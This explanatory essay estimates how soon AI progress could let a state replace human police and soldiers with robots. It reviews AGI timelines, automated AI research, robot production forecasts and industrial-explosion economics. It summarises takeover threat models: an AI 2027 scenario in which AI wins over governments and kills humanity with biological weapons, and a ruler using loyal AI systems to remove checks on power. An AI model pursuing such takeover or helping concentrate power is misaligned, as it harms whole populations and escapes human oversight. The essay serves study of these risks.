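# How fast AI progress could bring forward robotic coercion

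## What robotic coercion is and how AI progress bears on its date

Robotic coercion is the use of machines instead of people to threaten, restrain, detain or kill in order to make a population obey. No state rules this way yet. Armies and police forces own many machines, but people still steer them, repair them and decide when to use them, and people still make arrests and guard prisons. When this could change is a more pressing question now that AI speeds up its own development, because very capable AI might also speed up the design and manufacture of robots. How much it would do so is disputed, with some expecting robot forces within a few years of such AI and others only after decades.

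### Why rulers depend on enforcers

An enforcer is a person who applies force for a ruler, such as a police officer, soldier or guard. A ruler who wants to clear a capital of protesters needs thousands of them, and each has relatives, opinions and some idea of what will happen to him if the government falls. Enforcers can refuse an order, defect with their weapons, or leak a plan before it is carried out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and that this need spreads power through society.

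Petrograd in 1917 is the classic case of a government falling after its soldiers stopped obeying. On 26 February, by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. By nightfall tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and the government had no reliable force left in the capital. Nicholas II abdicated three days later. Crowds had also filled Russian streets in 1905, but most of the troops obeyed then, and the dynasty survived.

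In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought study, gives a possible explanation for why one regiment's refusal spread so fast. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. A regime that nearly all its soldiers dislike can therefore last for years, then collapse within a day once they expect it to fall. Singh writes about military coups, but his reasoning applies just as well to mutinies. Robots have no stake in who wins, so it does not apply to them.

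The check is unreliable. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but the army found other commanders who would. The check is also stronger in some countries than in others. Davidson thinks a US president would get little help from the military in overturning the constitution, because its members are loyal to the law and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. He argues that once robots can fully replace soldiers, it is an open question whether the military would remain loyal to the law, because current law might allow the robots to be programmed to follow the commander-in-chief.

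Rulers depend on workers as well as enforcers. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that had the guns and still handed power back, because the discontented made up so much of society that the country could not function without their cooperation. Robotic coercion alone would not have saved that junta, which also needed people to work. In *Democracy and Robots*, Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, combines both kinds of dependence in one economic argument. In his account, a government represses when repression costs less than the wealth it can extract, and shares power when repression costs more. Automation lowers the cost of repression and also makes most people less valuable as workers and soldiers. He makes an exception for knowledge work, which a government can hardly extract by force and has to reward, but AI that does knowledge work would gradually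 remove that exception.

### From AGI to robotic coercion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. AGI in this sense had not arrived by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tried six models, including two of the strongest available, on its own staff's tasks, and that none met its standard for an employee.

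How much work remains between AGI and a robot force depends on how AGI is defined, because some definitions include robots. The Forethought study concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and it includes physical work among that AI's abilities, such as controlling robots that can fully replace soldiers. By the time such AI exists, much of the work of building a robot force is already done. Under the narrower definition, which covers only cognitive work, that work is still to be done when AGI arrives, and one can ask how long it will take.

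That interval is the lag: the time from AGI to the day a state could hold down its population without human enforcers. By definition, then,

date of robotic coercion = date of AGI + the lag.

The lag has five parts. Engineers, human or artificial, need to develop control software that lets a robot walk through a crowded stairwell, handle a struggling person and tell a telephone from a pistol. They also need a hardware design with hands, joints and batteries good enough for the work. The third part is production of enough robots to police a country. The fourth is fielding, which covers testing, maintenance, integration with existing forces and the legal authority to use the machines. The fifth is overcoming resistance, since people will jam, trap, burn and hide from robots, and a force that works on a test ground may fail in a hostile city.

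Several of these can run side by side. Programmers can train control software in simulation or on older machines while others design the new body. A ministry can draft rules and test prototypes while factories are being built. Other steps have to wait for earlier ones. A factory cannot fully tool up for a joint until its design is finished, and no one can learn how a population will fight large numbers of robots until that many exist. The lag therefore equals the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which project planners call the critical path. If all five parts ran at once, the lag would equal the longest part.

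Suppose, for illustration, that control software takes two years, hardware design three, production four, fielding two and dealing with resistance one. Done one after another, these stages take twelve years. Now suppose software and design start together, production and fielding both start when the design is ready, and dealing with resistance starts once both are complete. The design is then finished after three years, production after seven and the whole process after eight. If AI cuts the software work from two years to two months, the lag is still eight years, because hardware design still takes three. If AI instead cuts production from four years to one, the lag falls only to six years, because fielding still takes two.

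Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. When a share *p* of a job becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Making half of a job ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster, and even infinite speed on that half would only double the overall speed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has seen the same effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

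### Two ways AI could bring the date forward

AI progress can bring forward the date of robotic coercion by making AGI arrive sooner or by shortening the lag between AGI and robotic coercion. People often confuse these two effects and may treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

If AGI arrives in 2030 and the lag is ten years, again purely for illustration, robotic coercion becomes possible in 2040. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the lag stays the same, the date moves to 2038. But the lag may be longer, because firms are already working on robots without AGI, and the earlier AGI comes, the less of that work they will have done by then. In the extreme case, motors, batteries and factories are ready in 2040 whatever happens in software, so AGI in 2028 means a lag of twelve years and the date does not move. Earlier AGI brings the date forward only to the extent that the remaining work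 needs AGI or goes faster with it.

AGI could shorten the lag between its arrival and robotic coercion by designing better robot joints, training control software, planning factories and directing construction. This could matter even if AGI came late. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, far abler researchers would also be working on robots near the start of the lag. How quickly that happens depends on how much of AI research AI can do.

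### Automated AI research in late 2026

Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI with little human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a leading model into research and engineering, which covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. AI systems would have to do both the research and the engineering for the work to be fully automated.

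METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at how far this has gone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which covered unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The company seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams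 Building AI*.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica puts it between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and at 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the case on trust. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. That is a serious limitation here, because starting up a factory and policing a street are both very messy work.

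AI's growing role in AI development is hard to doubt. Anthropic published figures on its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" a task means to do most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 items. One copy of Claude studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and another rated the degree of automation. Because Claude did the rating, the exact percentage deserves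 less weight than the rise.

METR agrees that full autonomy has not arrived. It says AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and based this on what it expected from future models.

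In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more research labour a doubled pace implies. Model capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and she assumes 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so progressing 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her guess for the present is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

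Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends Anthropic's automation figures and concludes that its research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Both forecasts extrapolate from short data series, and a single new bottleneck would make them wrong. But they make early AGI considerably more credible than it was a year before.

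The same evidence is much weaker for the lag, and Cotra's model helps explain why. If labour and experiments are equally important, ten times the labour with no more experiments gives a little over three times the progress. In a field where labour counted for only a quarter, because most of the time went on building prototypes and running bearings until they wore out, the same increase would give less than twice the progress. AI could do better if it also multiplied the workshops and test rigs, but it would need machines to do that, and the supply of machines is part of what is in question.

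### Four views of the date

Opinion on robotic coercion divides roughly into four camps. One expects robot forces within a few years of AGI, chiefly because machines that make more machines could cause an industrial explosion, a very fast growth in physical output. Another expects physical work to hold robots back for decades, however capable the software is. A third thinks robotic coercion doesn't require AGI, since today's drones and remote systems, some of which police already have, would let a small number of loyal operators control a large population. A fourth holds that a group could take power without any robots. Forethought, which also takes robot armies seriously, describes one way this could happen. A head of state fills the government with loyal AI systems, uses them for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and removes the remaining checks on his power while the army and the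 police are still human.

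## Published estimates of the time from AGI to mass robots

Several published forecasts give dates for robot production, for the size of an automated economy or for AI that could survive without people. These are not quite the same as the time from AGI to mass robots. The forecasts also count from different events, so two estimates of "five years" can describe quite different futures.

### *AI 2027* and its revised dates

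The best-known short estimate comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company whose AI takes over AI research. The company announces AGI in July 2027 and has superintelligence by December. In the branch of the story where nobody slows down, the United States and China each fear the other's new weapons, and in 2028 both set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones for high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

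That is about a year after superintelligence and seventeen months after AGI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors get this speed by assuming that civilian factories convert as they did in the Second World War, but faster because a superintelligence manages the work, and that most new capacity goes into building more capacity. They estimate a robot doubling time (the time it takes the stock of robots and the machines that make them to double) of about a year if the zones were self-sufficient. Trade with the ordinary economy shortens it. People do much of the early building, so the plan also needs many cooperative workers.

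Soldiers in the story are mainly targets. By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry. Robots never have to subdue a resisting population, because most people live comfortably and the AI has already won over their governments. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the team's modal, or single likeliest, year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the take-off in AI research slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives later medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human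 experts at virtually every cognitive task. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland moved from 2031 to January 2035. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, after coding agents improved faster than either man had expected, both had brought their medians forward by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

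In a July interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. In *AI 2040*, a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. In its next update, the project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and said that its forecasts hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

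All these revisions change the date of AGI or superintelligence, but not the one year that *AI 2027* allows between superintelligence and the production of a million robots a month. The group's forecasting model gives little basis for revising that interval, because it leaves out automated hardware research and the automation of the wider economy. If superintelligence came in 2030 and the rest of the scenario held, production would reach a million robots a month in 2031.

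### Todd and Kokotajlo on converting car factories

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from robots that can already handle many physical jobs, so his estimate leaves out the time it takes to develop them. He asks how many such robots the world's car factories could make, and works it out by weight:

90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots a year

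1.7 billion × 50% conversion efficiency ≈ 0.84 billion robots a year

Todd rounds the result to a billion and thinks the factories could reach it in under five years. The arithmetic gives only the capacity. He bases the timing on a comparison with the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years, and on the profits from a robot that would cost less than a dollar an hour to run. He also assumes that robots can replace workers. If they are clumsy at first, as he thinks likely, or if a public backlash keeps them out of many jobs, demand will be lower.

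If the car factories cannot be converted, Todd expects a much longer wait. Production would have to double nearly seventeen times to grow from about 10,000 robots a year to a billion. At one doubling a year, a pace Tesla often managed with cars, that would take about seventeen years. He guesses that superintelligence could make the process two to ten times faster than anything in the historical record. That speedup would cut the seventeen years to between about 1.7 and 8.5.

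Weight is a doubtful measure of how hard something is to make. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that a car tolerates loose fits, while a robot has many precise joints and needs its whole body calibrated, and estimated that going from laboratory to mass production would take twenty years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives some support to the concern about joints. It finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's speed into torque at a robot's joint, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Todd's billion is two thousand times as many. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise with demand, but Todd warns that a single part, such as a sensor, could become the bottleneck.

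Kokotajlo replied to Todd with two estimates. For a world without superintelligence, he looked at American-style wartime mobilisation. On his quick reading of the data, output of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He took this to support tenfold growth a year, which would increase the number of robots from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd answered that five such years in a row is a lot, and that wartime production did not quite achieve it. This objection is serious, because two years of tenfold growth followed by annual doubling would take about twelve years to reach a billion.

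Kokotajlo guessed that, with superintelligence in charge and governments waiving rules, robot production would reach a billion a year within about a year, and that most of these robots would be far better than today's. He found it easier to imagine production growing faster than this than slower, though he acknowledged that he might be biased. Todd thought a further fivefold speed-up plausible, which would give a similar result. Yet *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts production at only a million robots a month at that point, or twelve million a year. His two figures for the same moment differ by a factor of about eighty, so neither is precise enough to plan by. At one doubling a year, production would take more than six years to grow from the lower figure to the higher.

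### From AGI to a robot economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) measures time from the arrival of AGI. He assumes that AGI never becomes superintelligent and invents no new technology. Robot production would then rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Total physical output would take several years to double the first time and would later double about once a year. Binder derives this result from American data on what each industry buys from the others.

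Binder's estimate depends heavily on his claim that AGI would bring capable robots almost at once. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and that existing hardware is good enough for it. If so, control software and hardware design account for very little of the lag he estimates, and production accounts for most of it. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* is a little more cautious about the same stage. It argues that even once engineers have a perfect humanoid robot, producing millions will take years, whereas a newly trained AI can run in millions of copies straight away.

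*Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario by a former member of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot project and of Dyna Robotics, gives a slower forecast. In it, robots first spread through simple, repetitive jobs such as sorting packages and folding laundry, and the leading American firm in that business has just over 100,000 of them at work by 2030. Researchers remove the last obstacle to human-level AI on computers in 2029, robots with general abilities follow from 2031, and robots account for half the world's GDP by 2045. Gold, in *Research Notes*, also records the author's prediction that robots will outnumber people by 2045.

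The scenario therefore has general-purpose robots, which can do most manual tasks a person can in places built for people, about two years after something close to AGI, and a robot economy after sixteen years. In between, raw materials, factory design and the remaining human labour limit production. Its forecast is that the loop of robots building robots will take hold only ten to fifteen years after it was written, between about 2035 and 2040.

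In *Android Dreams*, employees at two leading American companies refuse to let their robots go to the military, but other companies sell theirs. The American military requires a person to watch and approve every violent act, and that person could still refuse an order.

### When AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a more demanding milestone, AI self-sufficiency. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient once it has enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing its own population even if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

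Cotra expects people to automate physical and mental work at the same time, and AI to become much more intelligent overall. She thinks control software is the main thing keeping today's humanoid robots from being useful. She also thinks superintelligent systems might bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee has long written about delivery robots and self-driving cars, and has found that physical projects take longer than people expect. Once engineers have a working prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

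Both estimates count from the time of the conversation, so they include the wait for AGI. If AGI came five years after the conversation, the lag from AGI would be five years on Cotra's ten-year figure and forty-five on Lee's median. *AI 2027* reaches the same milestone even sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI could turn on humanity as early as 2030, a little over two years after superintelligence, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive alone.

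The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | A million new robots a month | About 1 year | AI manages factories, rules waived, arms race |
| Kokotajlo's reply to Todd | Superintelligence | A billion robots a year | About 1 year | AI directs every stage, rules waived |
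| Todd, converted car factories | Robots can do many physical jobs | A billion robots a year | Under 5 years | Half of car-making capacity by weight carries over |
| Todd, without car factories | Robots can do many physical jobs | A billion robots a year | 17 years | Output doubles yearly, no help from AI |
| Binder | AGI | Tens of millions of robots a year | A few years | No superintelligence, no new technology |
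| *Android Dreams* | Human-level AI on computers (2029) | Robots account for half of world GDP (2045) | 16 years | Materials and human labour slow production |
| Lee, from prototype | Prototype with all human abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 years | Cost and repair improve slowly |
| Cotra | Time of the conversation | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Physical and mental work automated together |
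| Lee | Time of the conversation | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years | Physical projects run late |

### How the proxies mislead

Every end point in the table is a proxy for robotic coercion, and most come later than a ruler would need. A country of 100 million people with three police officers per thousand inhabitants would have 300,000 officers. Replacing each officer with three robots would take 900,000 robots, which is less than a month's output at the end of 2028 in *AI 2027*. Even within Epoch AI's limit on today's supply of reducers, the world's factories could make that many humanoids in under two years, though the government would have to buy all of them. In terms of quantity alone, a forecast of when the world will make a billion robots a year therefore gives too late a date for coercion.

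The share of robots in world GDP also gives too late a date for robotic coercion. Police and soldiers are a small part of any workforce, and a government that feared its own people could automate those jobs long before robots did half of all work.

Self-sufficient AI is an even later milestone, because a ruler with robot police can still have people run the mines and chip plants. Cotra calls it a late milestone and thinks weaker ones, such as the number of people an AI population still needs, will matter more for policy. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, but he doubts that people would put up with it. A ruler with robotic enforcers might not need their consent, but the workers would still have some power, as the junta in Ghana found.

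The production forecasts err in the opposite direction on what the robots can do, making coercion look closer than it is. In the discussion of Todd's post, one participant described the robots being counted as able to replace factory and construction workers, but said they may need to be plugged in often, work more slowly than a person at some tasks and wear out after a year. Such a robot could still transform an economy, but it would be a poor guard and a worse riot policeman, because riot police have to work away from power sockets. The forecasts also count robots as they leave the factory, before anyone has tested them on the public, trained a force to maintain them or learned how people fight back.

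Even self-sufficient AI might not be able to coerce people. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency imagines a world where everyone has died, so machines could pass it without ever having restrained a person who resisted. Still, AI that could run every mine and chip plant unaided would probably have most of the skills for policing, and self-sufficiency is much more likely to come after robots can coerce people than before.

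A ruler would need perhaps a million robots and could take the first million produced, so a general shortage of robots is a weaker reason to expect a long lag than a shortage of robots that can work among hostile crowds. Binder comes closest to forecasting when such robots will be available when he writes that an automated state would need "ever fewer soldiers". He gives no date for this, and none of the other forecasts gives a date for a robot police force.

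## The case for a short lag: machines that build machines

People who expect robot forces soon after AGI mostly argue from growth. Today a country that doubles its factories gets much less than double the output, because it lacks the workers to staff the new ones. Once robots can do the workers' jobs, including building robots and factories, the country can double its workforce along with its machines, and output roughly doubles too, which economists call constant returns to scale. The extra output is used to build more robots and factories, and the repeated doubling that follows is called the industrial explosion.

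Most economists don't expect explosive growth. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests this is because most economic models of AI implicitly treat it as a tool that complements human workers, whereas the growth argument assumes robots that replace them. The article cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 make total output grow by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, likewise finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. So the disagreement is largely about whether machines will ever do nearly all the work, and less about what would follow if they did.

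### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (May 2025). They expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has sped up its own development, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. They also expect it to be slower than that speed-up. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. For robots, they estimate a doubling time of one to four years. Feedback is also slower, because engineers can train a new AI system in months, while a new generation of robots needs new factories.

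The first stage needs no robots. AI plans the work and tells people what to do, much as in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output from studies of how much productivity varies among workers and among firms. In mostly manual jobs, someone three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker, and they suppose that AI instruction could bring ordinary workers close to that. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying roughly 2 for workers by 3 for firms gives a factor of six. People who lost office jobs would also move into physical work, and with some further rounding up, Davidson and Hadshar arrive at about ten times today's physical output.

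The factor of 3 for firms looks too high. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind Binder's growth estimate, uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AGI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Closing a third of the 50% gap would raise output by about 17%. Replacing the factor of 3 with 1.17 reduces the tenfold gain to about fourfold. The data on existing firms do not support assuming that AI would run a plant better than anyone does now, though it might.

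Even a fourfold gain would help a state with enough willing workers to build its first robot factories before robots could build them.

Once people are working as efficiently as they can, further demand would draw in machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical tasks gradually until they can do every job involved in making robots, from mining and smelting to chipmaking and assembly. The robots would then reproduce collectively, without any single robot having to copy itself. The earliest autonomous robots may well specialise in making more robots, since that would be their most profitable use. A ruler who wanted robot guards would then have to adapt machines designed for factories.

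Davidson and Hadshar think that competition for speed would eventually lead to a last stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of larger structures. Their reason is that small things are quicker to build than large ones, and small organisms reproduce faster. They use biology to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit flies, which have brains and respond to what they sense, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion of them, or more than ten thousand for every living person. A government could police its population with a minute fraction of that number, so the lag depends on how fast the early doublings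 go.

### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it. One way is to ask how quickly existing factories could reproduce their own value. Value added is what a factory's output is worth minus the materials and services it buys. If all of it went into new capital, then

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

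$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2 years

The figures are for American manufacturing in 2022. Davidson and Hadshar print the fraction upside down and give the totals in billions instead of trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing value added for that year at $2,684.5 billion. If new machines started work at once, compounding would shorten the two years to about 1.4, but wear and tear would lengthen the time again.

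The calculation favours a short doubling time in some respects, because it counts goods such as biscuits and shampoo as if they were machine tools and leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories rely on. Davidson and Hadshar accept that the estimate is a bit aggressive, but they think very capable AI could run factories so much better than people that it would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they settle on roughly a year or less. This adjustment relies on the same gains from better workers and better-run firms as the tenfold figure, so Binder's plant data count against it as well. Without the adjustment, the estimated doubling time stays near two years.

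The other way is to ask how soon a robot would earn its own price. Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do any physical task as well as a person, that cost what the best humanoids cost now, and that AI directs as skilfully as the most productive workers direct themselves. Then

doubling time ≈ cost of a robot ÷ yearly earnings of a robot

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

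Davidson and Hadshar print this ratio upside down too. Earnings of $240,000 a year come to about $27 for every hour of the year, so the estimate assumes the robot works almost nonstop. They think five months is too short because robots need factories and machinery to work with, and that stock must also grow once there are more robots than it can support. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Then they halve it, assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of building a robot and that AI would do it for almost nothing. The result is again about a year or less, and they trust it less than the estimate from factory capital.

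*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the same price and also estimates that a robot would pay for itself in under six months, but treats this figure as conservative. It argues that such returns would attract heavy outside investment, so robots could multiply faster than their own earnings allowed, until factories could not build them any faster. This is a fair point about finance, but it leaves factory capacity as the limit, which the estimate from capital tries to measure.

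A year is thus a rough central figure. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and Davidson and Hadshar write at one point that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

### From 100,000 robots to 10 million

When Davidson and Hadshar wrote, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been built. Suppose a country has 100,000 robots that can do all the work of making more, and it wants 10 million. That hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, or about 6.6 years at one doubling a year.

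Growth may also speed up. Manufacturers usually get cheaper at making something the more of it they have made, and if a robot costs half as much to build, the same resources build twice as many. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, makers of hardware halved their costs after production had doubled between 1 and 2.5 times, while energy industries needed 2 to 10 doublings and the economy as a whole about 3. For robots they guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If it takes three, the first three doublings last a year each, the next three half a year each, and the remaining 0.64 of a doubling goes at a rate of one every three months:

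3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.25 ≈ 4.7 years

The table repeats the calculation for both ends of their range. It also shows how long it would take to reach 900,000 robots, the size of the robot police force in the earlier example of a country of 100 million people.

| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | Years to 900,000 robots | Years to 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate never changes | 3.2 | 6.6 |
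| 5 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Acceleration greatly affects when a robot economy arrives, but unless it is very rapid, it barely affects when a robot police force does, because the force is complete after about three doublings. The length of the first doubling matters much more. If it is two years instead of one, every figure in the table doubles.

### Binder's economy without workers

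Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, grounds the argument more firmly in economic data. He argues that AGI could run existing machines, since remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to predict how objects behave. Such machines include remote manipulators, which operators have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

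These examples are good evidence for work on objects that stay put, such as parts being welded. A person can pull away or throw a blanket over the camera, and Binder does not discuss any task that involves handling a person who resists.

He then calculates that a robot costing $30,000 and working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate five months, almost entirely because they assume the robot costs more than three times as much.

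The growth estimate itself comes from input-output analysis, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The American government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything, then on a path of steady growth

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

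Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *Ax* is what the industries use up in producing it, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. Only one value of *g* allows every industry's output to be positive, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. Economists name it after John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

Suppose that an economy makes a single product, and that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement parts, and needs 80 cents' worth of capital. The remaining 40 cents can add 40/80, or half, to the capital stock each year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69/*g*, where *g* is the yearly growth rate, so this economy doubles in 1.4 years. Its growth rate depends mainly on how much machinery it takes to make machinery, and hardly at all on the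 price of labour.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports the growth rate for the real economy after each complication Binder adds. The table converts these rates to doubling times, both for plants that keep today's hours and for plants that run around the clock except for maintenance.

| Complication added | Doubling time, today's hours (years) | Doubling time, around the clock (years) |
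|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and installation take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Households consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's main estimate is a doubling time of about one year, or well under two years with construction delays, which matches these figures. To account for the delays, he assumes that money is tied up for six months on average in a new building and one month in new equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. A coarser version of his method, applied to 17 other advanced and middle-sized economies, also gives doubling times mostly between 1 and 2 years.

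Binder understates the effect of more expensive robots and chips. He writes that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not significantly affect the growth rate, yet in his technical tables it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's working hours. This matters because nobody knows how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder uses an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and its plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

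### The slower first build-out

All this describes an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, which no present economy does. Machinery is about 1% of American output, but would be 17% in an economy arranged to grow as fast as possible. Primary metals would rise from under 1% to nearly 7%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition while keeping household consumption at or above its present level. Binder measures progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build.

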